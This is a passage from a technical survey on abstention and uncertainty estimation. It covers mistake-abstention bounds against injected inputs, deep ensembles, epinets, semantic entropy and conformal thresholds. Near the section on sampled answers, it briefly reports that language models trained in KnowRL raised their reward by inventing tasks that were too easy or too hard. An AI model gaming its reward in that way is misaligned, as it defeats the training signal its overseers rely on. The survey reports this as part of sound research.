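In a preprint from February 2026, Edelman and Goel proved that a learner that doesn't know the clean distribution must sometimes do far worse, even for a class of VC dimension 1. In this class, the inputs are the nodes of a tree, and each rule assigns 1 to the nodes on one path from the root to a leaf and 0 to all other nodes. They had announced the result in an earlier version, *Optimal Lower Bounds and New Upper Bounds for Sequential Prediction with Abstention*.

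The adversary picks a random path and divides a run of a million rounds into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds. Each input in the first block is a random child of the root, which has 1,000 children, only one of them on the path. Inputs in the second block are children of that one node, and so on down the tree. One randomly chosen block is clean and the adversary injects all the others, but nothing in the stream indicates which block is clean.

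Until the positive child of a block appears, each new child has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being positive, so answering 0 adds at least 0.001 mistakes on average. Abstaining adds 0.001 false abstentions on average, because the block has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being clean. About 430 such doubtful inputs appear in each block, or 430,000 in total, so the expected number of mistakes and false abstentions combined is at least about 430 for every learner. This number grows with √T. A learner given the clean distribution could abstain in the other 999 blocks without any false abstentions and answer 0 in the clean one until it saw the positive child, making at most one mistake.

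For classes of VC dimension 1, Goel and colleagues had already found a learner that comes within logarithmic factors of √T. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, a February 2026 preprint that later appeared at the Conference on Learning Theory, gave the first algorithm for every class of finite VC dimension. It assumes an oblivious adversary, which fixes its injections in advance. The algorithm runs a candidate learner for every small set of rounds, and each candidate estimates shattering probabilities from its set as if that set were clean. One of the sets is clean, and its candidate makes few mistakes.

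The algorithm doesn't know which candidate that is, so it takes a majority vote. It excludes candidates that have made too many mistakes and ignores each candidate's first answers. The remaining votes come from candidates that have answered often and rarely been wrong, so the majority is usually right. The number of candidates is astronomical, but the bounds depend only on its logarithm. For any α between 0 and 1/3, the algorithm makes on the order of T^(3α) mistakes and d²T^(1−α) false abstentions, ignoring logarithmic factors. At α = 1/4, both grow as T^(3/4). These bounds are meaningful only for very long runs. With d = 10 and a million rounds, the bound on false abstentions is at least a million for every permitted α.

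### Counting what the history leaves open

*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs* replaces the candidates with a potential that the learner calculates from all its past examples, clean or not. A set of past examples is *free* if the labels of all the other examples still allow every possible labelling of that set. The potential is the sum of β^|U| over all free sets U, where β is small and |U| is the number of examples in U. The empty set contributes 1. As before, the learner abstains if either label would leave more than three quarters of the potential.

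For thresholds, the only free examples are the two at the ends of the gap, so the potential is 1 + 2β. Either label for an input inside the gap would leave the potential unchanged, so the learner abstains. For singletons, after m different negatives, all of them are free, because any could have been the positive one, and the potential is 1 + mβ. Labeling the next input "negative" would raise the potential slightly, while "positive" would mean the earlier examples were no longer free and lower it to 1 + β. With β = 0.001, the learner abstains on the first 335 inputs and then starts answering "negative", while the consistent selective strategy would keep abstaining.

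Shattering probabilities are estimated with a sum because an adversary could lower the share of past sets that are free, but not the sum, by injecting many copies of an old input. No copy is free, since the other copies fix its label, so the share would fall towards zero although the learner had learned nothing.

Each new example multiplies the potential by at most 1 + β, and each mistake reduces it by at least a quarter. Since the potential starts at 1 and never falls below 1, the number of mistakes is at most on the order of βT.

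The bound on false abstentions uses *exchangeability*, the fact that independent draws from one distribution are equally likely to arrive in any order. In any history, there are only about 2d/β examples that the learner would abstain on if they came last. An oblivious adversary's injections don't depend on the order of the clean inputs, so the latest of i clean inputs is one of these examples with probability at most about 2d/(βi). Summing over the run gives on the order of (d/β) ln T false abstentions. A refined potential that gives older examples more weight removes the logarithm. The argument would still hold if the adversary chose the clean inputs too, as long as they arrived in random order.

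For any α with 0 ≤ α < 1, the learner can therefore keep mistakes to the order of T^α and expected false abstentions to the order of dT^(1−α). For d = 10 and a million rounds, α = 1/2 gives 1,000 mistakes and 10,000 false abstentions, ignoring constant factors. The preprint also runs up to d copies of the tree construction side by side to show that no learner can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor. That factor may be large. Balancing the two kinds of error makes both of the order of √(dT), or about 3,200 in this example, but the proofs show only that some adversary can force about three errors in total and that the learner makes at most about 21,500 mistakes.

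### Hidden labels and adaptive adversaries

In some applications, the learner sees the label only if it answers. This makes no difference if it knows the clean distribution, because it then needs a label only after a mistake. If it doesn't know the distribution, its labelled history would contain only inputs it chose to answer, and the clean ones among them would no longer be exchangeable. The learner can instead store every input without its label, delete rules only after mistakes, and periodically restore the full class of rules. Against an oblivious adversary, this achieves the same trade-off up to constant factors and an extra term of the order of d ln³ T. A KWIK learner has the opposite restriction and sees labels only after abstaining, so under that restriction these learners would not see the labels they need most, which are the ones that reveal their mistakes.

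An adaptive adversary is harder to handle when the clean distribution is unknown. It can inject inputs close to a clean one that has just arrived, so swapping two clean inputs would also change the injections between them. The learner can then no longer compare different orders of the clean inputs within the same history.

Edelman and Goel avoid this problem for some classes by using small groups of past examples that certify a label whatever else the adversary injects. For straight lines in the plane, their learner's expected total of mistakes and false abstentions grows with T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. They contrast this with ordinary training on a fixed dataset, where an attacker can prevent reliable learning of straight lines by adding correctly labelled examples. The attacker adds many examples to cause an error on one chosen input. In the injection model, the attack would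 still cause that error but would add little to the total.

*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* extended the results to linear classifiers in any number of dimensions. For these classifiers, a limited number of labels can produce only a limited variety of version spaces, so one clean sample can give accurate estimates for all of them at once. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs* improved the bounds for n dimensions to the order of T^α + n⁵ ln⁵ T mistakes and n⁵ T^(1−α) ln⁵ T false abstentions, even when labels stay hidden after abstentions. In ten dimensions with a million rounds, n⁵ ln⁵ T is about 50 billion, far more than the number of rounds, so the result describes only how errors grow in extremely long runs. The proofs are also very new. According to the preprint, GPT-5.6 Pro and GPT-6 Astra were used to improve parts of the arguments for adaptive adversaries and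 hidden labels, and the authors verified the results themselves.

Nobody has yet shown whether a learner can handle every class of finite VC dimension against an adaptive adversary without knowing the clean distribution.

### Noise and running time

As with CAL, one wrong label can make any of these learners delete the true rule. Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, studied noisy labels, where the adversary still controls only the inputs but chance flips some of the labels. For thresholds, Heinzler bounded the mistakes and false abstentions of a learner that abstains in a disagreement region. The main difficulty is deciding when the labels are strong enough evidence to shrink that region. The thesis also corrects inaccuracies in the 2023 proofs and explains the obstacles to extending the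 methods based on shattering to noisy labels.

The general algorithms are also too slow to use. To calculate the history potential directly, a learner has to check every set of up to d past examples. With d = 10 and 1,000 past examples, there are about 2.6 · 10²³ sets of ten. Calculating the other potentials also typically takes time exponential in d. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs* leaves open whether a learner could get similar guarantees efficiently, for example by repeatedly calling an ordinary training program.

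## Replacing the set of consistent rules with ensembles and Bayesian neural networks

The exact methods described so far do not work for large neural networks. Each rule in a network's hypothesis class is a setting of what may be billions of weights, and training returns only one of the settings that fit the data. Tracking all the others is impossible, and it would hardly help because, as noted earlier, when a network can memorise arbitrary labels, the settings in its version space give different labels to almost every new input.

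Training tends to find networks that correctly label most inputs similar to the training data. Designers therefore check whether the networks that training is likely to produce disagree about an input, and ignore consistent rules that training would rarely find. The learner then abstains rarely enough to be useful, but a unanimous answer is no longer guaranteed to be right, because the true rule may be among those ignored.

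*Query by committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) is an early version of this idea, proposed for active learning. The learner draws a few rules at random from the version space and requests a label if they disagree. Two independent draws from the four cat rules disagree about the lion with probability 1/2 and about the dachshund with probability 3/8. If only one rule in 1,000 differs from the rest, as can happen with singletons, two draws disagree with probability 0.2%. The consistent selective strategy would always abstain on such an input, and an adversary could make that one rule the true one.

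### Deep ensembles

The most common committee of neural networks is a *deep ensemble*. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave this recipe:

1. Set up several copies of a network, five by default, each with different random initial weights.
2. Train each copy on the whole training set, in its own random order, with a *proper scoring rule*. This is a loss that is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities are the true ones, such as the usual log loss.
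3. For a new input, average the probabilities that the copies predict.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried *bagging*, which trains each copy on a random resample of the data, but it made the results worse. A resample as large as the original dataset contains only about 63% of its distinct examples, and deep networks usually do better with more data. The random starting points alone made the copies different enough for good results.

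Training and running five networks takes five times as much computation as one. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) includes *BatchEnsemble* among its more efficient variants. Its members share most of their weights, and each member modifies a shared weight matrix with a rank-one matrix, which can be stored as two lists of numbers. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the members share a million weights and each adds 2,000 of its own.

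### Separating noise from disagreement

An ensemble's average prediction can't distinguish the lion from the blurred photograph in the opening section, but its members' individual predictions can. Let pₘ be member m's prediction, p̄ the average over M members, and H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) the entropy of a prediction in bits. The total uncertainty then has two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + disagreement

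The average entropy of the members' predictions estimates the noise in the labels, and the remaining entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction measures epistemic uncertainty. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) describes this remainder as the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, which is how much the uncertainty about the label would fall, on average, if one knew which member was correct.

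| Members' probabilities of "cat" | Average | Total (bits) | Label noise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| many members, spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

Total uncertainty is the natural score for avoiding errors, while disagreement among the models seems better for choosing which labels to request, because more labels can't remove noise.

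The last row shows a weakness of this measure. An ensemble whose members' predictions are spread evenly over all probabilities seems to provide no information about the picture, yet its disagreement score is much lower than that of two confident members that contradict each other. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) similarly argues that mutual information measures divergence rather than ignorance.

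### Getting a committee from one network

*Dropout* is a training technique that sets randomly chosen units of a network to zero at each step. Engineers normally switch it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. Their method, *Monte Carlo dropout*, runs the same input through the network T times with different units set to zero, averages the outputs and treats the T passes as members of an ensemble. For numerical outputs, the predictive variance is the variance between passes plus a constant noise term 2Nλ/(pl²), where N is the number of training examples, λ the strength of the penalty on large weights, p the probability of keeping a unit and l a length scale that the designer chooses.

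Gal and Ghahramani tested this on measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Far beyond the training data, a network with ordinary dropout predicted an implausible value with high confidence. With Monte Carlo dropout the prediction was still implausible, but the outputs varied enough between passes to show that the prediction was uncertain.

They also proved that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference in a particular model. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues objected that the right distribution over weights must depend on the data, but designers may set the dropout rate without looking at it. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) notes that later work found the approximation can be very poor.

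A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each weight. Bayes' rule determines what this distribution should be after training. The result is called the *posterior*, and nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some runs in the largest attempt to sample from the posterior with the best available method needed over 60 million passes through CIFAR-10, a set of small images. Other researchers still doubted that the samples covered the whole posterior.

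The *Laplace approximation* is much cheaper and works on a network that is already trained. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, describe these steps:

1. Train the network as usual, with a penalty on large weights. Up to a constant, the training loss is then the negative logarithm of the posterior, so training ends near a peak of the posterior.
2. At the trained weights, compute the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.
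3. Approximate the posterior by a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained weights, with the inverse of the Hessian as its covariance matrix Σ.
4. For a new input, average the predictions over this distribution.

If the loss rises steeply when a weight changes, the data determine that weight well and its variance is small. The Hessian for a million weights has a trillion entries, so engineers often compute it only for the last layer and keep the other weights fixed. For a last layer with 512 input features and a single output, the Hessian has about 262,000 entries.

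For two labels, the last layer turns the features φ of an input into a score f, and the variance of that score is v = φᵀΣφ. The averaged probability is then approximately

sigmoid(f / √(1 + πv/8))

where sigmoid(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). A score of 4 gives a probability of 98% if v is zero but only 77% if v is 25. The variance is large when φ points in a direction that the training data hardly cover, much like the uncertainty measures in KWIK regression. However, if the earlier layers give an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one, the variance is the same for both.

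### Training a small network to disagree with itself

Osband and colleagues use drawings that could show a rabbit or a duck to explain what a committee should get right. Suppose a network gives each label a probability of 1/2, and two people label the same drawing. If the drawing is ambiguous, all four pairs of labels have probability 1/4. If the drawing is clear but the network lacks data, the two labels will match, so "rabbit, rabbit" and "duck, duck" each have probability 1/2. These *joint predictions* therefore show whether more data would help. A network that predicted ambiguity and one that predicted a match both have a log loss of one bit on a single label, but if both people answer "rabbit", the first has a loss of two bits on the pair and the second has a loss of one.

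An *epistemic neural network* takes an additional random input z, and changes in its output as z varies represent epistemic uncertainty. Osband and colleagues' version adds a small network, the *epinet*, to an existing one:

output(x, z) = base(x) + learned(φ(x), z) + prior(φ(x), z)

Here φ(x) contains features from the base network, for example its last hidden layer. The prior is a network with fixed random weights. Training draws random values of z and reduces the ordinary loss, without letting the epinet's gradients alter the features. For each z, the trainable parts learn to offset the prior on the training data. Where there are no data, nothing forces them to offset it, so different values of z can still give different answers. To make a prediction, the system runs the large base network once and the epinet many times.

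On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Osband and colleagues added an epinet to a trained image network. The epinet used 30 random numbers for z and had 50 hidden units in its learned part. The combined network made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of those networks. Its error rate on single images hardly changed, which suggests the benefit may be smaller for a system that only abstains on its least certain inputs. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) reports a large advantage in joint predictions on shifted data too.

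### How well the scores find errors

Each of these methods gives every input a score, but the designer still has to choose a threshold for abstaining, as the next section explains. Most tests of these methods therefore measure how well the score ranks inputs.

In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many methods on ImageNet with ResNet-50, a standard image network. They rejected a growing share of the test images, most uncertain first, and averaged the accuracy on the rest over all rejection rates and three runs. A single ordinary network was highly competitive. Some methods beat it, and how they built their ensembles seemed to matter more than how they represented uncertainty. *Evidential* networks, which learn to output their epistemic uncertainty directly, did consistently worse than the single network.

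Deep ensembles had a clearer advantage on unfamiliar inputs. Hofman and colleagues mixed ImageNet photographs with pictures from very different collections, and disagreement between ensemble members separated the two clearly better than a single network's score did. An ensemble is therefore easier to justify when a designer expects unfamiliar inputs than when all inputs will resemble the training data.

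Disagreement was less useful for choosing which labels to request. On two datasets of tabular records, Hofman and colleagues started with 1,000 labels and requested 1,000 more in each of ten rounds. No method beat an ordinary network that requested labels where its two most probable answers were closest in probability, and most didn't beat the same network with labels requested at random. Total uncertainty also worked better than disagreement alone, contrary to the argument above. Hofman and colleagues suggest that noise is high near the boundary between categories, where labels are informative, and that poor estimates of disagreement may explain the result.

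On CIFAR-10, ensembles beat the ordinary network, but mainly because they were better classifiers. Even with random requests, they matched the ordinary network's best results. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) had already examined whether a designer needs an ensemble. In Osband and colleagues' ImageNet tests, increasing size reduced classification error more for a single network than for an ensemble of smaller ones. The ensemble gained more from size only on joint predictions.

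Combining the methods doesn't reliably help either. Jordahn and colleagues trained each of their models 30 times on two image datasets, a set of film reviews and a set of molecules. They compared ordinary ensembles with Bayesian ensembles, whose members had a Laplace or similar approximation. When they ranked five methods by the probability each gave to the correct outputs, an ordinary ensemble of 20 networks had the best average rank, 2.2, and a single ordinary network had the worst, 4.6. The Bayesian ensembles did slightly better on unfamiliar data, but often had worse results on familiar data.

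More accurate probabilities do not necessarily improve abstention. *Temperature scaling*, which divides all of a network's scores by one constant, can correct overconfidence, but it hardly changes how inputs rank by confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that temperature scaling greatly improved the match between confidence and accuracy but did not bring the ranking closer to the ideal, in which all errors are rejected before any correct prediction. Deep ensembles did improve the ranking.

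The same paper tested how the ranking changes when the inputs shift, using artificial shifts and Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset of tissue images whose test images come from a different hospital system. As the shift grew stronger, the results fell further below those of an ideal ranking, so the classifiers increasingly gave wrong answers with high confidence. This agrees with 2019 tests by Ovadia and colleagues, which *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) cites as evidence that many uncertainty measures get worse under shift. Kirsch cites the same tests as showing that ensembles did better than more complex Bayesian methods on many tasks. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026), a comparison on tabular data, found that a shift increased disagreement substantially on one dataset but changed it little or not at all on two others.

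### When all the members are wrong together

Five networks trained on the tank photographs from the opening section could all learn to classify by brightness. They would then all give the same wrong answer for a Soviet tank photographed on a cloudy day. Different starting weights don't help if training leads all the networks to the same mistake. Their agreement is then no evidence that an answer is right, just as when a hypothesis class lacks the true rule.

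Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, showed that the members of an ensemble can agree on a wrong prediction even if the network is flexible enough to represent the true function. They trained a deep ensemble on artificial data. On the left, the true function oscillates rapidly and the data have hardly any noise. On the right, the function is simple and the data are very noisy. *Regularization*, the part of training that favours smooth functions, kept every member from following the oscillations. The members agreed on a wrong curve on the left, and the ensemble's estimate of the noise there included the resulting errors.

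In such ensembles, each member predicts a mean and a variance for the output. The learned variance is roughly the true noise plus the square of the error in the mean. If the true output is always 1 and every member predicts a mean of 0, each member learns a variance of about 1, so the ensemble's noise estimate is high even though its members agree. Total uncertainty would still be high enough to justify abstaining here, because the training data expose the error, but a learner that queries labels only where its members disagree wouldn't query any. Where there are no training data, the learned variance may not reflect the error.

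Jiménez and colleagues also point out that each method captures only some of the reasons trained networks differ. If all members of an ensemble learn from the same dataset, their disagreement doesn't measure how much the results might change with another dataset of the same size. Bagging would partly address this, but it made predictions worse in the experiments with deep ensembles.

Larger networks can also disagree less without being more accurate. Kirsch first showed this for ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. If networks vary independently, the averages of groups of 16 vary only a quarter as much as single networks do, so the groups seem to agree even if the networks inside them don't. He suggests that a wide network may average over its own units in a similar way. In his experiments with handwritten digits, wider networks were about as accurate as narrower ones but disagreed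 less, even on unfamiliar pictures. Their disagreement separated digits from pictures of clothing slightly better, but because it was lower overall, a designer who moves to a larger network can't assume that the old threshold for abstaining still works.

Several methods make ensemble members differ more. Fixed random priors, like the one in the epinet, also improve ordinary ensembles, and Osband and colleagues found them necessary for good joint predictions on small artificial datasets. Kirsch recovered some of the lost disagreement by splitting a large trained network into varied sub-models. Rejectron goes furthest by searching for a rule that fits the training data but disagrees as much as possible on the test inputs. If the network can fit any labelling, this search could succeed on nearly every input, and the system would again abstain almost everywhere. The designer has to decide how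 unusual a network that disagrees with the others may be, and the training data can't determine this.

### Disagreement among sampled answers

Training several copies of a large language model is usually too expensive, but a single model can produce different answers to the same question because it chooses its words partly at random. Comparing the texts directly would count "Paris" and "It's Paris" as a disagreement. *Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed in 2024, compares meanings instead:

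1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Use a second model to judge whether one answer implies another, and group answers that imply each other.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups' shares.

If ten answers all mean the same thing, the entropy is zero. If they fall into groups of six, three and one, it is about 1.3 bits, and the system might abstain. For longer texts, *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) applies the method to individual claims. It samples 25 responses, sorts them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and calculates the entropy across the three groups.

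According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), Farquhar and colleagues showed that semantic entropy detects some false answers, which they call confabulations, and works on unseen kinds of question. Semantic entropy alone does not distinguish ignorance from a question with many right answers. For example, a model asked to name any European capital may give ten different ones, all correct.

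Errors that the model repeats every time are the more serious problem. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 answers per question from four language models on science and trivia questions. They called an error *self-consistent* if all 15 answers had the same meaning as the model's wrong main answer. They measured each detection method by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random wrong answer a higher error score than a random right one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. A repeated wrong answer has the lowest possible entropy, so it looks at least as reliable as any right answer.

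Tan and colleagues also compared nine models from two families, ranging from one billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. If this continues in newer models, semantic entropy will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

A different model often doesn't repeat the error. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues used this to build a detector. They trained a small network, or *probe*, to recognise errors from the internal activations of the model that wrote the answer. They trained another on the activations of a second model reading the answer, then took a weighted average of the two scores. When they trained and tested on the same dataset, adding the second model raised the AUROC on self-consistent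 errors by between 0.015 and 0.082, for example from 0.85 to 0.93. Unlike semantic entropy, the probes need answers already marked as right or wrong.

Other work reduces the number of samples that semantic entropy needs or adds further signals. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate of the entropy to reach the same performance with 41% fewer samples on average. *Semantic Energy* (2025) replaces the entropy with a score based on a formula from physics, and reports an average gain of over 13% in AUROC on cases where semantic entropy is confident. On the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone reached an AUROC of 0.595, while the best run of a detector that combined it with 30 other measurements reached 0.825. These gains come from the developers' own tests. The results also depend heavily on which errors a test contains, since semantic entropy scored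 0.595 on this benchmark but Tan and colleagues found 0.9 on some errors.

Agreement can also become less informative if a model is trained to produce it. Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, had two small language models invent tasks and judge eight times whether they could do each one. The reward was the share of judgments that matched the majority, so eight identical wrong judgments received the same reward as eight right ones. On a separate set of answerable and unanswerable questions, one model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 56% to 63% after 30 rounds. But the models learned to raise their rewards by inventing tasks that were far too simple or too complex, which Kale and Dhami had to filter out.

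## Setting the abstention threshold with held-out data

A designer can set a threshold for the scores in the previous section using *calibration data*, labelled cases that the model didn't see in training. The resulting guarantees hold for any model, even an inaccurate one, as long as future cases come from the same source as the calibration data.

### Ninety-nine cases and a cut-off

*Conformal prediction*, which Vovk, Gammerman and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, returns a set of labels instead of a single label. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, *split conformal prediction*. With 99 calibration cases and a permitted miss rate of 10%, it works as follows:

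1. Train the model on other data.
2. Give each calibration case a score that is high when the model fits its true label badly, such as one minus the probability that the model assigns to that label.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For a new input, calculate the score of every possible label. The prediction set contains all labels whose score is at or below the cut-off.

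Suppose the cut-off is 0.7, so the set contains every label with a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives a picture a 95% probability of being a cat, the set contains only "cat", and the system answers. If the probability is 60%, the set contains both "cat" and "not cat", and the system abstains.

The set misses the true label only if that label's score is above the cut-off. When the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, every ordering of the 100 scores is equally likely, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, if we ignore ties. It is at or below the cut-off when its rank is 90 or lower, which happens with probability exactly 90%. The proof needs only exchangeability, which also limited false abstentions in the section on injected inputs. For n cases and a miss rate of α, the cut-off is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With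 eight cases and α = 10%, that rank would be 9, but there are only eight scores, so the set has to contain every label and the system always abstains.

A KWIK learner needs a hypothesis class that contains the true rule, but its guarantee then holds even if an adversary chooses the inputs. Conformal prediction doesn't need such a class, but its guarantee fails if someone chooses inputs on which the model does badly, because high ranks then become more likely than low ones. Suppose engineers calibrate the tank classifier from the opening section on more photographs of Soviet tanks in sunshine and American tanks under cloud. The classifier will do very well on those photographs, but the guarantee won't apply to a Soviet tank on a cloudy day.

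The sets remain valid when the model is bad, but they are less useful. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that a set of all labels trivially contains the true one, so a good method keeps its sets as small as possible. If the scores are random noise, each set is a random selection of labels, large enough to contain the true one 90% of the time.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. Across calibration sets of 99 cases, the probability that a new prediction set contains the true label has a standard deviation of about three percentage points. With 1,000 cases, the probability is typically between 88% and 92%, which Angelopoulos and Bates consider good enough for most purposes.

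### What the 10% refers to

*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) turns conformal prediction with two labels into a classifier that answers only when the prediction set contains exactly one label. An empty set means neither label fits well, which suggests an unfamiliar input. A set with both labels means the input is ambiguous.

It is tempting to conclude that at most 10% of this classifier's answers are wrong. But the 10% is a share of all inputs, including those on which it abstains, and a set with both labels can never miss. If half the inputs get one label and the other half get two, all the misses are among the answers, and 20% of the answers are wrong. An empty set always misses, so the general formula for two labels is

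error rate among answers = (miss rate − share of empty sets) / share of single-label sets

If 4% of sets are empty and 50% contain one label, a miss rate of 10% means 12% of answers are wrong. With more than two labels, larger sets can also miss the true label, so the formula gives only an upper limit on the share of wrong answers.

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that earlier papers had used several formulas for this error rate, none of them correct for a fixed calibration set. With a fixed set, the true miss rate depends on which calibration cases the designer drew, so a correct statement of the bound includes the probability that it holds.

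A larger share of single-label sets lowers the upper limit on the error rate among answers. If the share rises from 50% to 80%, at most 12.5% of answers can be wrong. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) builds sets that balance a small average size against a high share of single labels, with the same guarantee on misses.

### Bounding the error rate among the answers

A designer who wants at most 2% of answers to be wrong can also bound selective risk directly. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, start with a trained classifier and any confidence score:

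1. Sort the calibration cases by confidence and set the threshold at the middle case.
2. Count the errors among the cases at or above the threshold, and calculate an upper bound on the true error rate there.
3. If the bound is below the target, try a lower threshold. Otherwise try a higher one. Halve the range each time until it cannot shrink further.

The upper bound is the error rate at which the probability of seeing as few errors as were observed, or fewer, is δ/k. Here δ is the permitted probability of failure and k is the number of thresholds tried. Dividing δ by k ensures that all k bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. With 5,000 cases, k is 13. If δ is 0.1%, a threshold then needs at least 943 cases above it to bring the bound down to 1%, even if none of those cases is an error.

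Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method with δ = 0.1%, using the network's highest probability as the confidence score. On CIFAR-10, their network had an overall error rate of 6.5%. With a target of 1%, it answered 78.6% of about 5,000 test images and got 0.92% of those answers wrong. On ImageNet, they used about 25,000 images for calibration and as many for testing. For ResNet-50 they report:

| Target error rate | Test error rate | Share of images answered |
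|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 25.9% |
| 5% | 4.7% | 48.8% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 65.0% |
| 20% | 19.6% | 86.8% |

In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) choose a threshold by testing, for each candidate, the hypothesis that its selective risk is above the target. Suppose the target is 15%, and a threshold leaves 1,000 calibration cases answered, 120 of them wrongly. If the true error rate were 15% or more, the chance of so few errors would be at most about 0.4%, so the threshold seems safe. But with 1,001 candidates, an unsafe one could pass by luck. The simplest correction divides δ by the number of candidates. For δ = 10%, each threshold would have to pass at a level of 0.01%, and the threshold in this example would fail.

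A less wasteful method tests thresholds one at a time, each at the full 10% level, from the most cautious down, and stops at the first one that fails. It can select an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, which happens with probability at most 10%. The designer has to fix the order before looking at the calibration data.

The tests can also enforce several limits at once. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a system on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images to reject at most 5% of ordinary images and to include the true label in at least 99% of the prediction sets for the rest. The system also rejected over 99% of pictures from ImageNet. With δ = 10%, about one run in ten broke at least one limit, roughly the rate the guarantee allows. A designer who deploys only one system may therefore want a much smaller δ.

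### Limiting wrong answers as a share of all inputs

*Conformal risk control* extends conformal prediction from misses to other losses. The loss must have a maximum value and never rise as the threshold becomes more cautious. For losses between 0 and 1 and n calibration cases, the designer chooses the least cautious threshold whose average calibration loss is at most α − (1 − α)/n. The expected loss on a new case is then at most α. For α = 10% and 1,000 calibration cases, the average loss must be at most 9.91%.

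Selective risk, the error rate among answered inputs, doesn't meet the condition on the loss because it can rise when the system abstains more. If a system gives 50 answers, five of them wrong, and a stricter threshold removes ten right answers, the error rate rises from 10% to 12.5%. The share of all inputs that get a wrong answer does meet the condition, because abstaining more often can never raise that share. A designer can therefore keep wrong answers below 10% of inputs, but if the system answers only 20% of inputs, nearly half its answers may be wrong.

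*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) first selects which inputs to accept, then calibrates prediction sets only for those. It gives guarantees for the share of inputs accepted and for the risk among them. Its two versions performed almost identically in tests, although one was slightly more cautious because its guarantee must hold with high probability over calibration sets. Neither version has a guarantee for rejected inputs, which go to a person or a more specialised model.

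Some operators also need to know whether abstaining is worthwhile, for example when a system sorts chest X-ray reports for radiologists. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives simultaneous bounds on the risk among accepted outputs, the share of outputs accepted and the net benefit. The bounds hold even though the designer uses the calibration data to choose both a risk threshold and an abstention threshold. For the risk alone, simpler methods can give tighter bounds.

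Some targets require a lot of abstention whatever the method. Suppose a system that answered everything would have an average loss of μ, and no single loss exceeds M. If it answers a share p of inputs with an average loss of at most α, then μ is at most αp + M(1 − p). It must therefore abstain on at least

(μ − α)/(M − α)

of all inputs. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) applies this to language models that identify names in text, with M = 1 and a target of 0.10. A model with 72 billion parameters has an average loss of 0.24 and must abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs. A model with three billion has a loss of 0.42 and must abstain on at least 35.6%.

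These minimums assume that the score ranks every bad output below every good one. Reducing the error rate of Geifman and El-Yaniv's CIFAR-10 network from 6.5% to 1% would require abstaining on at least 5.5% of images. The network abstained on 21%, mainly because its confidence was also low for many images it classified correctly.

### Robots and language models

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction for robots whose plans come from a language model, with possible next steps in place of labels. If someone asks for "the cup" and there are two on the table, the prediction set may contain a step for each, so the robot asks which one the person means. The correct step is whatever a person marked as correct in the calibration scenes.

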